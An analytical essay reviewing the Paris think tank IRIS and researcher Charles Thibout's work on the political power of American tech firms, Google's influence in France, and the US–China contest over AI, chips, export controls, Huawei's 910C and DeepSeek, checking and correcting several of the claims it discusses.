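# IRIS on Big Tech power and the US–China technology rivalry

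## What is IRIS, and who writes there about digital power?

The Institut de relations internationales et stratégiques (IRIS) is a Paris think tank that studies international relations and defence. Three questions recur in its work on digital technology: how much political power the largest American technology firms have, how the United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips that run it, and whether Europe can control technology it largely buys from abroad. The main author on these questions is Charles Thibout, a political scientist and associate researcher at the institute.

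### The institute and its money

IRIS, legally a non-profit association, says it was created in 1991 through a private initiative. Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the national statistics office's register, lists the association as active since June 1988, so the legal body may be a little older than the think tank. Since 2009 IRIS has had public-utility status, which the French state grants to associations that serve the general interest. Pascal Boniface directs IRIS. At the end of 2025 Michel-Édouard Leclerc, head of the E.Leclerc supermarket chain, chaired its board of former ministers, diplomats, writers and company executives.

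IRIS's *Rapport d’activités 2025* (2026) reports turnover of €6.17 million for the year, with 84% from the private sector, 15.5% from French public administrations and 0.5% from international organisations. IRIS runs a school with about 560 students and also sells studies to clients, and the breakdown does not separate school fees from commissions, so the private share is hard to interpret. IRIS directs two of its fourteen observatories under contract to the armed forces ministry, one on energy supply and one on climate and defence, but has no such contract for its observatory on digital technology.

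IRIS's *Charte déontologique* (2025) commits the institute to take no instructions from any public or private body. Outsiders can check this to some extent. IRIS's *Activity Reports* page mentions regular audits by the state's audit court (the Cour des comptes), annual accounts in the Journal officiel and an entry in the EU Transparency Register. Accounts can show where money came from, but not whether a client's interests influenced a particular study.

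The closest comparison in France is the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), which Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979 and which became a foundation in 2022. Ifri's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) presents it as the French reference on international questions. IRIS instead claims to be the only French think tank in the field that combines a research centre with a school that awards degrees. IRIS's *L’expertise stratégique en toute indépendance* (2017) also describes it as the only French think tank of international standing that began as a wholly private venture. Both institutes work on technology, and Ifri has a centre on the subject, where Mathilde Velliet has worked since 2021. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II contre la gouvernance du numérique*, discussed the Trump administration's campaign against digital regulation, which Thibout had discussed for IRIS seven months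 earlier.

### The observatory and its experts

IRIS groups its work on technology in an observatory, which in practice is a theme with a director and a few contributors. The launch brochure, IRIS's *Observatoire géopolitique du numérique et des technologies émergentes*, says the observatory aims to give public and private decision-makers independent expertise on technologies such as AI, blockchains and quantum computers. The observatory has three areas of research. The first is the cables, data centres, components and raw materials that digital technology depends on, and the conflicts over them. The second is regulation, including clashes between rival laws and standards. The third is the spread of digital tools through the economy and the state, and the resulting dependence on suppliers.

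Camille Boulenguer, the director, is a permanent staff researcher whose fields include industrial economics, taxation and the illegal economy. The other three experts in the brochure are associates, who work with IRIS from posts elsewhere. Rémi Bourgeot is an economist who covers globalisation, finance and industry. Ophélie Coelho, a doctoral student in Paris, joined in 2025 and studies digital multinationals and their dealings with states. She published an article in Annales des Mines in 2023 on how far digital life depends on undersea cables. Thibout covers the large American and Chinese firms, as well as technologies with both civil and military uses.

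The observatory's output is modest. IRIS lists six items on the observatory's English page, dated from May 2024 to November 2025, and three of them are interviews. IRIS also held four events under the observatory's name between February 2025 and April 2026, the latest a conference on the geopolitics and economics of AI. Much of Thibout's writing on digital power predates the listed items or appeared elsewhere, so his career is a better guide to that writing than the observatory's list.

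### Charles Thibout

Thibout earned master's degrees in contemporary history and in European and international affairs in 2015. According to his 2024 CV, he was a researcher at IRIS from 2017 to 2019 and has been an associate since. From 2018 to 2020 he was also editor-in-chief of the morning programme on France Culture, a public radio station. He began a doctorate in political science at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2019 and completed it in 2024. For three of those years he was employed by the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which promotes breakthrough technology in Europe, under a state scheme that subsidises employers of doctoral students. He has advised the foreign ministry's planning staff, the Centre d'analyse, de prévision et de stratégie, as an outside expert. By September 2025, when he gave the IRIS interview *Trump, Brussels and the Digital Giants* (2025), he was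 a lecturer at Sciences Po Strasbourg and a member of its research laboratory SAGE. IRIS's online biography still lists him as a doctoral student.

Thibout studies people who move between public and private positions, and he has himself advised a ministry and worked for an organisation with a stake in European technology policy. His findings on Google rest on archives and interviews, so these posts are no reason to doubt them, but they are a reason to examine his recommendations for France and the European Union more closely.

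### GAFAM, BATX and the field of power

GAFAM stands for Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Microsoft. French officials use the term, as journalists do. HATVP (2025), the authority that keeps France's register of lobbyists, applies it to the five companies that have historically led the digital sector. Wiart explains in *Les stratégies des GAFAM* that Google and Facebook offer free services and earn their money from advertising, while Amazon, Apple and Microsoft mainly sell products and paid services. Each company first dominated one activity, and all five have since moved into one another's markets.

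Thibout uses "GAFAM" in two senses. The broad sense also includes Cisco, IBM, Intel, Oracle "and a few others". The strict sense, which he needs for figures on revenue or lobbying, covers only the five companies. A statement about "the GAFAM" can therefore rest on evidence about one company or about a dozen, and the reader has to check which. The acronym also leaves out most chip designers and the specialised AI laboratories, which matter a good deal in the rivalry with China.

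The Chinese counterpart, BATX, stands for Baidu (search), Alibaba (online trade), Tencent (messaging and games) and Xiaomi (phones). Pairing the two acronyms misleadingly suggests that the two groups match. An information report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, adds an H for the telecoms firm Huawei and cautions against assuming that these firms mirror the GAFAM. Thibout's account of Chinese AI in 2019 gives prominence to SenseTime and iFlytek, two firms outside the acronym.

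The term "field of power" comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He described society as a set of fields, each with its own stakes and measure of success, such as recognition from peers in science or profit in business. People at the top of their fields meet in the field of power, where political, administrative and economic elites compete and form alliances. They also struggle over how much assets such as money, a degree from an elite school or a senior state post are worth relative to one another.

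For Thibout, the concept replaces an almost unanswerable question, whether Google is stronger than France, with one that a researcher can investigate: how do Google's people gain a recognised place among the French elite? *Have digital giants taken control?* (2025), a Polytechnique Insights column with Thibout and the economist Joëlle Toledano, gives the example of Google, which in 2013 obtained a seat on the board of the Paris section of MEDEF, the main employers' federation. The method's great advantage is that careers and appointments of this kind leave records. It is less useful for studying power that comes from owning a cable or a data centre, which does not depend on personal connections.

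### States or firms?

The vocabulary reflects a choice about who counts in world politics. Realism, one of the oldest schools of international relations, treats states as the main actors. They seek power and security in a world with no authority above them, and firms are among the resources they use. A transnational view treats firms as actors in their own right. In *La compétition mondiale de l’intelligence artificielle*, Thibout (2019) devotes half of the article to each view of the race for AI and cautiously favours the transnational one.

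Thibout called the state-centred reading legitimate, and the history he told supports it. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener was working on predictive anti-aircraft fire for a government defence committee as early as 1940. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency began to fund AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its first contract was worth $2.2 million, and it renewed the funding every year for more than a decade. Funding nearly stopped in the mid-1970s because of a lack of results. It rose again after Japan launched a computing programme in 1982 with an initial $850 million, and the United States responded with a billion-dollar programme of its own. Thibout explained the present contest in much the same way. The United States adopted a strategy in 2014 to offset the military rise of Russia and China. China took AI seriously from 2016, when a program from Google's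 subsidiary DeepMind beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and it published a national plan the next year.

The case for the transnational view starts from who holds the technology. Governments in liberal democracies, Thibout argued, had gradually left industrial capacity to private firms, until many states could obtain advanced AI only if those firms agreed to supply it. The five GAFAM spent more than $70 billion on research and development in 2017. France planned to put €1.5 billion into AI over several years. (The first figure covers all research and the second only AI, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still very large.)

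Thibout also gave examples of firms acting independently abroad. Google opened an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, when the US government already feared losing its technological lead to China, and Amazon and Microsoft announced similar centres in Shanghai in September 2018. Diego Piacentini, a former Apple and Amazon executive, ran the Italian government's digital policy from 2016 to 2018 and represented Italy on digital issues at the G7 and G20.

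The Beijing centre is the best of these examples because Google's interests visibly diverged from Washington's there. Thibout later called such cases "strategic disjunction", and AFEP, the French association for political economy, took up the term in the call for papers for its 2025 congress. A realist could still reply that Washington had not tried to stop Google and may well have been able to. The Italian case proves less, because a government may appoint a former executive simply for his skills, and Thibout offered no evidence that Amazon or Apple gained from the appointment.

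His choice also applied only to the United States and its allies, which he read in transnational terms. His reading of China was state-centred. There, he argued, the Communist Party sets the direction and the firms carry it out, which is close to what a realist would expect. By the interview of September 2025 he had moved some way towards a state-centred reading of the United States too. He spoke of an "imperialist mission" that the US administration assigns to the digital firms and argued, with a reference to Max Weber, that the firms need political power and administration to defend their interests at home and abroad.

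### How much weight each kind of work can bear

Thibout has made related arguments in a thesis, in journals, before parliament and in the press, and how thoroughly they were checked varies a good deal. The thesis, *Google : une entreprise d'influence ?*, is the strongest source. It combines interviews, the archives of ministers' private offices, web archives, direct observation, network analysis and prosopography (the systematic comparison of careers across a group of people). Five academics examined it alongside his supervisor, Antoine Vauchez, but it covers only one firm in one country.

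Four articles in peer-reviewed journals come next. Two are about Google, one on its recruitment in France between 2002 and 2012 and the other on its relations with the American federal government. A third, the 2019 article on the AI race, is a survey of official documents, press reports and other people's books, so peer review supports its argument more than it adds new facts.

Two essays in *La Revue internationale et stratégique*, IRIS's own quarterly, are harder to classify as peer-reviewed or not. One, from 2020, is about technology in the conflict between the United States and China; the other, from 2022, is about the GAFAM and the state. Thibout (2022) listed both as peer-reviewed in an earlier version of his CV, but in the 2024 version he moved them to the journals without peer review. The later listing is safer to follow, and the correction matters because these essays contain some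 of his broadest claims. Wiart chose the 2022 essay as the single text to represent Thibout's thinking on the GAFAM.

Parliamentary testimony is expert opinion on the public record. Thibout's CV lists four appearances before the Assemblée nationale between 2020 and 2024, including the hearing on digital sovereignty recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2020). An invitation shows that legislators wanted his view, but no referee checks his answers. Policy notes on the IRIS website, such as the one on chips from January 2026, are written even more quickly. They are useful for following events, but their figures need checking against the original sources.

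Interviews carry the least weight on their own, though some draw on stronger work. The September 2025 interview with Thibout has three footnotes, which cite his thesis, a volume edited by Vauchez, and a book by Sylvain Laurens, who examined the thesis. This research is real, but it comes from one small circle, so it doesn't independently confirm what Thibout says. He also predicted in the interview that European institutions would more or less comply with American demands, which he called conjecture.

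IRIS takes no official position, so none of these texts represents the institute's view. Its researchers are free to argue as they see fit, within the law and the standards of scholarship. The experts on digital technology come from different disciplines, and their vocabulary suggests that they disagree. Coelho lists "private imperialism" among her subjects, which implies that companies take the initiative, while Thibout's phrase "imperialist mission" implies that the White House does.

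## How do American technology firms gain political power?

### Public money

Thibout argues that the American state helped to build the GAFAM. He made this argument most fully to French deputies in November 2020, at the hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Charles Thibout* (2020). He said the federal government regulated the patent market and brought universities, start-ups and large companies together through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also helped the firms win markets abroad, protected their market at home, and gave them subsidies, tax exemptions and lucrative contracts.

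Google is his best example. He doubted that it would have risen so fast if the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other federal agencies had not supported the work of Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford. In their 1998 paper on the search engine, Brin and Page acknowledged the NSF's support for the Stanford digital library project, to which DARPA and NASA also contributed.

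The Facebook example is much weaker. Thibout said that the company would "perhaps" not exist without "possible" money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm. But Facebook was already running when Peter Thiel made the first outside investment in 2004, and there is no public record of In-Q-Tel investing in it. In-Q-Tel did invest in two companies that would have been better examples: Palantir, the data-analysis firm that Thiel co-founded, and Keyhole, whose mapping software Google bought and turned into Google Earth.

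His examples of tax relief and contracts also need some correction. Amazon owed no federal income tax for 2018, but it did owe some for 2019, the year he seems to have meant. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the $10 billion cloud contract that he credited to Microsoft, and it later divided the work among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

Other writers give a similar account of the firms' origins. Fontanel and Sushcheva, in *La puissance des GAFAM*, trace them to a public good that the military-industrial state and academic research developed before the internet opened to commerce. Pisani (2020), in *Big Tech et politique*, recalled visiting a university laboratory that had helped Silicon Valley take off, where everyone he asked about funding mentioned grants from the Pentagon or the CIA. Public money helps to explain why the dominant digital firms are American, but it does little to explain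 why these five became dominant, since many other companies could also draw on publicly funded research.

Thibout also made a stronger claim in 2020, that the state had steered the firms' decisions in what amounted to an administered economy. Research grants don't show that, and his own 2019 article on the AI race suggests otherwise. It describes an American government that offered subsidies, tax relief and good contracts in the hope that firms would share their innovations, and that had no settled AI strategy despite a series of plans. I can't reconcile the two descriptions, and the 2019 one fits the evidence better.

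### Eric Schmidt and the Pentagon

By 2020 Thibout was using the word "hybridisation" for the movement of people and functions between firms and government, which blurs the line between them. His main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Schmidt donated to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, advised him privately and then held several official posts at the White House. In March 2016 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, made him head of a board that advises the Pentagon on innovation and buying technology. Schmidt was still executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the time. In that Pentagon role he regularly attacked the department's bureaucracy and urged the department to leave more to private firms.

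Schmidt held both positions when Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, launched Project Maven in April 2017. Under the project, Google was to design image-recognition systems to help American drones watch and identify targets. Work left the Pentagon that July and later became Schmidt's deputy on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission's members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and research directors from Microsoft and Google, so companies that hoped to sell AI to the government were also advising it.

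This is a plain conflict of interest, but Thibout offers no evidence that Schmidt obtained the Maven work for Google. He also omits that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 and that the company announced it would not renew the contract. Schmidt's position gave Google access to the Pentagon, but it could not keep Google in the project once its staff objected. Google has since returned to this kind of work. Hardeveld (2025), in a University of Amsterdam thesis on Google's expansion into security, concluded that the company had only become more involved in security and war since 2018. The thesis's examples include a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to build a cloud computing system for the Israeli government.

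Thibout's lobbying figures, which come from the research group OpenSecrets, suggest that Schmidt was not an isolated case. The five GAFAM spent more than $64 million on lobbying in 2018, a tiny sum compared with their combined revenue, which Thibout puts at about $700 billion. Of the 450 lobbyists who worked for them in the 2017–2018 session of Congress, 364 (81%) had previously worked in the White House, Congress, a department or an agency. This share is more informative than the spending, but Thibout doesn't compare it with the share at banks or drug companies, which also hire lobbyists from government. It is therefore hard to say whether the GAFAM's lobbying is unusual or simply reflects their size.

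Thibout returned to the subject in a 2021 article, *Google et l'État fédéral états-unien*. In the title of an earlier conference version, he asked whether Google acts as a relay for the state, contests it or merges with it. His 2022 essay on the GAFAM and the state covers all three possibilities. According to Wiart's summary, government departments came under pressure to digitise from the 1990s, and the firms became their suppliers, increasingly in security and defence. The firms' spending on campaigns and lobbying rose sharply in the 2010s. Thibout calls the result a "reciprocal fusion", in which the firms need the state's support and the state needs their technology for a growing number of tasks.

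Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, describe a "privatization-dependency loop" in Washington. In earlier privatisations, the state bought particular services from companies. Now, they argue, technology firms supply the digital infrastructure and computing capacity on which core functions of government run. This seems a more lasting source of power than a seat on an advisory board, because it remains when the people change.

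The American state brought monopoly cases against Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple between 2020 and 2024, which weakens the argument for "fusion" between the state and these firms. Thibout told the deputies in 2020 that Apple's former vice-president for government affairs had joined Joe Biden's transition team, and he took this as a sign of hybridisation, but Biden's Justice Department sued Apple in 2024.

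### Business in China

In his 2022 essay, Thibout traces part of this friction to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, exposed American mass surveillance. The firms learned that closeness to Washington could lose them business abroad, and they began to keep more distance from it. His main evidence is the AI centres that Google, Amazon and Microsoft opened or announced in China in 2017 and 2018. Amazon and Microsoft announced theirs at a Shanghai conference organised by several Chinese state bodies, including the country's main economic planning agency.

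Washington did object to Google's work in China. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Patrick Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon official, and the country's top general said that this work benefited the Chinese military. Thibout overstated their testimony when telling the deputies that the two men had spoken of treachery by Google. It was Thiel, by then a Facebook director and a supporter of Donald Trump, who called the company's conduct "seemingly treasonous" a few months later.

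But the firms' independence in China seems to have had limits. Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025, and one of its scientists attributed the closure to tension between the United States and China.

### How Google became French

In the United States, the GAFAM could draw on decades of shared history with the state, but in France they had to start from nothing. Thibout's doctoral thesis traces how Google gained political power there. Thibout used career data, archives and interviews to study both Google's recruits and the officials who dealt with them. The jury voted unanimously to give the thesis HATVP's research prize (HATVP, 2026).

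Google set up its French subsidiary in 2002. In the 2025 interview *Have the digital giants taken control?*, Thibout says that French industries began attacking the company in 2003 and that politicians soon took up their complaints. In 2005 President Jacques Chirac tried without success to start European projects that would compete with Google. From about 2010, French politicians began to see Google as a possible partner, and the tax authorities, for example, used its technology. Thibout thinks this also suited the politicians, because associating with Google made them look able to act when they had little power to do so.

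By then Google had spent years trying to gain acceptance as a national firm in France, a process Thibout calls "indigenisation". It first hired French staff, including former senior civil servants. These hires didn't strengthen its political ties enough, so in the 2010s it relied more on alliances with French businesses. As part of this shift, it won a seat on the board of the Paris employers' federation in 2013.

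In 2016, investigators searched Google's Paris offices in a tax case. According to Thibout, no company in France had faced a search on that scale, and employees experienced it as an attack. Google responded by doing all it could to look like a normal, responsible company, entitled to the same privileges as large French ones. Google had decided to become French before the search, since Thibout's own dates place the hiring and the employers' seat earlier, although in the interview he makes it sound as though the decision came afterwards. The search probably marks the start of what the thesis calls "normalisation".

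Google's activities in France illustrate how American technology firms gain political power. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in 2021, its representatives described the AI research centre that Google had opened in Paris in September 2018. Google's chief executive had announced the centre alongside President Emmanuel Macron. It had about a hundred engineers and worked with INRIA, the national computing research institute. Google also paid for a chair at the École polytechnique and ran digital training for French businesses.

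Thibout also found influence in the other direction. French leaders used Google for their often contradictory purposes, and in the process some political roles changed in ways that suited the company. This is the most interesting claim in the thesis and probably the hardest to prove, because French politicians had other reasons to embrace digital business.

The French lobbying register gives some reason for caution about applying this story to other firms. *La représentation des intérêts des GAFAM depuis 2020* (HATVP, 2025) counts the activity reports that the five firms and their agents filed between 2020 and 2024.

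| Company | Activity reports, 2020–2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Google | 247 |
| Amazon | 118 |
| Facebook | 85 |
| Microsoft | 56 |
| Apple | 27 |

One report can cover several actions, so the number of reports reflects the range of subjects better than the amount of lobbying. Google still stands out because it filed 21 reports on one 2023 bill to regulate the internet and also lobbied on laws about animal cruelty and military spending. Microsoft's French revenue in 2022 was about four times Google's, but Microsoft filed fewer than a quarter as many reports.

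A researcher is therefore most likely to find an elaborate effort to win acceptance at Google. The thesis can show that indigenisation happens, and how, but not whether Microsoft, which has sold software to French ministries for decades, ever needed it. Some French research points to a wider pattern. In *Lobbyiste un jour, lobbyiste toujours ?*, Courty (2024), who was one of the thesis's examiners, studied people who move between public office and private posts and spend part of that time as lobbyists. *GAFAM Nation*, an account by the free-software association April of a report by two journalists, describes something closer to "passive lobbying", in which officials depend on the firms' tools and can hardly imagine an alternative, and most of this would not appear in career data.

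### Will the GAFAM kill the state?

Pascal Boniface, the director of IRIS, asks this question in a chapter title of his book *Géopolitique de l'intelligence artificielle* (Eyrolles, 2021), but he makes no prediction in the title. The book opens with quotations from Vladimir Putin, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, who all treat digital technology as a matter of state power.

The political scientist Allison Stanger argued in La Vie des idées (2022) that power in the free world had already passed from government to Big Tech. She cited the ability of Google, Twitter and Facebook to silence an elected American president, referring to the suspension of Trump's accounts in January 2021. Joëlle Toledano, in her joint interview with Thibout, gave another example from that year. When Australia wanted Google and Facebook to pay its press more, Facebook blocked news for Australian users, which also took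 down government pages with emergency information. Australia passed its law, but only after changes that made it more acceptable to the two companies.

Thibout takes the opposite view, that the firms need the state. In his September 2025 IRIS interview, he said that Max Weber's remark that capitalism requires bureaucracy also applies to the digital age. The Australian case is compatible with this view, because Facebook won concessions from a medium-sized foreign state but did not replace the government or escape the law. The firms faced a harder test at home in January 2025, when Donald Trump, whom they had publicly humiliated, returned to the presidency.

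### The firms and Trump's second term

At Trump's inauguration, the heads of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta stood with Elon Musk behind the president and in front of his cabinet picks. In *Les nouveaux conseillers du prince* (La Grande Conversation, 2025), Kamel El Hilali interprets the scene as the outcome of a long convergence between the federal government and the technology industry. The economist Cédric Durand argues in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille* that the alliance is a new stage in the rise of "techno-feudal" lords, while Thibout sees signs of allegiance.

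Trump's legal settlements with technology companies support Thibout's reading. Trump had sued over his suspended accounts, and in 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle, X about $10 million and YouTube $24.5 million. Stanger uses these companies as proof of private power, but they would have had little reason to pay Trump if they had supplanted the state.

When Musk and Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that NASA used to carry its astronauts, then took it back within hours. Musk's companies are not part of the GAFAM and depend unusually heavily on public contracts. But the episode suggests that each side can hurt the other, which fits Thibout's older idea of interdependence better than it fits simple allegiance.

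Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) reaches a similar position. The think tank places the firms and the Trump administration in a single ruling coalition, and treats both their closeness and their conflicts as structural features of how the United States develops technology. On this view, a quarrel does not mean that the alliance is ending. This theory is hard to test because almost any behaviour would fit it, whereas Thibout's claim that the firms need the state could be proved wrong.

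The firms' allegiance in Washington may also be awkward for their European offices. Thibout noted that their lobbyists had spent years earning recognition from European elites, and that an aggressive American stance could undo some of that work. He still expected the relationship to adapt, partly because he thought European governments were moving towards Washington's positions anyway.

He also wondered whether a latent rift might open between the companies' leaders and their staff, who largely side with the Democrats on social questions such as immigration and minority rights. The Maven revolt shows that such a rift can open and that staff can win. Staff have fared worse more recently. In 2024 Google dismissed about fifty employees after protests against the Israeli contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its post-Maven pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The big firms had also been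 cutting jobs since late 2022, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to rebel.

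## What does IRIS say about the US–China contest over AI and chips?

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

Chinese technology firms have much less freedom than American ones to quarrel with their government. Thibout described their position in his 2019 article on the AI race. He also traced Beijing's serious interest in AI to March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol.

He explained why a board game could have this effect. Go began in China in the first millennium BC, and its principles overlap with those of Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*. The Communist government made it an emblem of national pride, especially because players from Japan, the old rival, had dominated it for decades. An American company's victory therefore came as a shock. During the match, the official newspaper China Daily asked whether people were prepared for the rise of AI. Party and army bodies held seminars,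 and in July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan.

AlphaGo was probably a trigger, but sixteen months passed between its match with Lee and China's plan. In that time the Obama White House published its own AI research plan, and AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in China. Thibout doesn't weigh these events against the Lee match.

His figures for the plan are wrong, and the error affects his argument. He reports a budget of $22 billion, rising to $60 billion by 2025, and an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. These are roughly the dollar values of the plan's three targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan has no such budget, so he seems to have mistaken the first two targets for public spending. He may well be right to doubt that countries such as France could match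 China's financial power, but these figures don't support that doubt.

### The techno-party complex and Alibaba

Thibout calls the close ties between China's technology firms and the Communist Party a "techno-party complex". The party's military commission tells companies and universities what to work on and pays for it, so that civilian research also serves the army. In March 2017, the state planning agency chose Baidu to lead a national deep-learning laboratory. One of the laboratory's partners was Beihang University, which coordinates much of the army's aerospace research, including on autonomous drones. The government gave each large firm a national AI task: self-driving vehicles for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent, computer vision for SenseTime and speech for iFlytek. At the 2020 hearing before the Assemblée nationale, Thibout added that party cells sit on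 the firms' management committees and that the law requires firms to share information with the intelligence services.

The assignments are weaker evidence of state direction than they look. Baidu had worked on self-driving cars since 2013, and Alibaba had launched a traffic-management system in Hangzhou in 2016. The government may largely have made official what the firms were already doing.

The hearing took place on 12 November 2020, nine days after Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. When a deputy asked about this, Thibout called it a small sanction and said the model would last for several more years. He based this on the heads of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu having become vice-presidents of an internet security commission in 2018. He took their appointment as proof that the state trusted their companies, and he did not expect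 that to change soon. The commission he mentioned seems to have been the China Federation of Internet Societies, an association under the internet regulator, and a vice-presidency there is much less than a share in state power.

Within weeks, in December 2020, regulators opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba, and in April 2021 they fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). Its founder, Jack Ma, largely withdrew from public life and gave up control of Ant in 2023. The crackdown also reached Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi. Thibout was wrong about trust, but the firms' compliance strengthened his claim that the party has the last word. Xi Jinping received Ma again in February 2025, when Beijing wanted private companies to invest.

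A harder problem for the theory is that the list of 2017 and 2018 did not predict which companies would lead. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no national task, yet their models became the best-known Chinese challengers to American AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot was founded only in 2023.

### Chips: from Japan to the CHIPS Act

The 2019 article hardly mentions chips, which have since become the main object of the dispute. IRIS published a long, unsigned note on them in January 2026. One possible author is the economist Barbet, who has long published on protectionism and trade disputes. His spring note for IRIS on data centres, *Le projet Stargate* (Barbet, 2026), describes the AI supply chain in similar terms. This attribution is only an inference from subject and style.

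The note's main idea is that each country can hurt the other. American firms dominate AI models, cloud computing and AI chip design, while China mines about 70% of the world's rare earths, which are needed to make many electronic components. In 2025 China threatened to restrict rare-earth exports, and Washington quickly dropped a plan for much higher tariffs.

The history starts with Japan. In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling memory chips abroad at unfairly low prices. Washington threatened sanctions and in 1986 obtained a price floor and easier access to the Japanese market. The World Trade Organization (WTO) dates only from 1995, so Washington could not have followed its anti-dumping procedure, as it should have according to the note. The rules in force were those of the WTO's predecessor, the GATT. The United States did also open anti-dumping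 cases, and it suspended some of them as part of the deal. The price floors followed each Japanese producer's own costs, not American production costs as the note claims, so its conclusion that the deal punished Japanese firms for being more competitive doesn't stand. The broader point, that Washington used trade threats to protect its chip industry long before it worried about China, is still correct.

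Production moved to Asia anyway, first to Japan, then to South Korea, Taiwan and China. American firms increasingly designed chips and left the manufacturing to others. The note puts the American share of world production at 37% in the early 1990s and 12% now. Washington tolerated this while the factories were in friendly countries, but grew more worried as China caught up.

Joe Biden responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for factories and $13 billion for research and training, and gave a 25% tax credit for investment in new plants. Firms that took the money could not expand advanced production in China for ten years. The note's figures are right, but it omits that Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025.

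### Export controls and the levies on Nvidia

The policy combined subsidies with export controls. The note dates a ban on selling Nvidia's H100 and H200 to China to 2022 and adds that Nvidia could still sell China a weaker chip, the H20. Neither the H200 nor the H20 existed in 2022.

| Nvidia chip | Rule for sales to China |
| --- | --- |
| H100 | Banned since October 2022 |
| H800, a version made for China | Legal until October 2023 |
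| H20, a weaker version made for China | Banned in April 2025; allowed again that summer, with 15% of sales to the US government |
| H200, on sale from 2024 | Banned until December 2025; then allowed for approved buyers, with a 25% levy |
| Blackwell series | Still banned under the December 2025 deal |

The author calls the 15% payment a kind of export duty. That description is fair, but it raises a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration structured the 25% levy as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad. Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying either chip to protect Huawei's sales.

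A 25% levy on the H200 is hard to reconcile with a security rule, because the payment doesn't reduce any danger the chip poses to the United States in Chinese hands. In *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the EU's security research institute, Teer (2025) argued that Washington had stopped trying to keep the largest possible lead and begun to bargain. He attributed the change to China's cuts in mineral exports, which disrupted American defence and civilian industries. This evidence supports the IRIS note's description of American policy as erratic.

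### How Huawei builds the 910C

The note uses Huawei's 910C, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, to show China's drive for independence, though the chip's supply chain makes it a less straightforward example.

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs the chip. To manufacture it, Huawei used TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. This should have been impossible, because the United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 extended the ban to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology (the note treats these as a single step). But Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, placed orders with TSMC, and the silicon ended up in Huawei's processors. The note describes Sophgo as under investigation, but Washington had already blacklisted it in January 2025.

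The memory came from Samsung in South Korea. The United States restricted sales of this type of memory to China in December 2024, so Huawei has had to draw on stocks or find another supplier. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, assembles the parts. It can also etch processors itself, but with older machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Teer notes that ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), have never reached China because the Netherlands has withheld the export licence since 2019. A Shanghai company is trying to build a substitute.

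Huawei's 910C, the chip at the centre of China's strategy of independence, therefore needed Taiwanese silicon, Korean memory and Dutch machines. A lot got past the export controls, but Huawei can't simply reorder what it obtained through Sophgo. The note also reports that Chinese authorities regard the 910C as equal to the H200, although it puts the Chinese industry about four years behind Nvidia. These assessments conflict, and the authorities may be exaggerating the performance of a national product. *China's AI Rise* (Bourgeot, 2026), an IRIS analysis published six months later, placed the 910C's predecessor, the 910B, behind even the H100.

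### Does DeepSeek show that the controls failed?

In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones and cost much less. According to the IRIS note, DeepSeek may have done this by obtaining banned H100s through other countries or by learning to do more with the permitted H20s. The note concludes that, in both cases, DeepSeek's success calls the controls into question.

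DeepSeek's own account fits neither explanation. In its December 2024 technical report, the company said it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800s. These chips computed about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with one another more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around that limit. The H800 could be legally sold to China until October 2023. If this account is right, the first version of the rules had a gap, which Washington closed after a year, and DeepSeek's success is little evidence for or against the stricter rules that followed.

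Even on its own terms the argument is too quick. If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips, that is a reason to enforce the rules better, since nobody pays smugglers for chips they don't need. The note's evidence of smuggling is a 740% rise in Nvidia's sales in Singapore, but Nvidia records sales by billing address and says it ships very few of these chips to Singapore itself. (Smuggling does happen, and Singapore has prosecuted people over it.)

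Efficiency doesn't make chips unnecessary either. DeepSeek published its methods, so American firms with far more chips could use them too, and a cheap model attracts users whose requests also take computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

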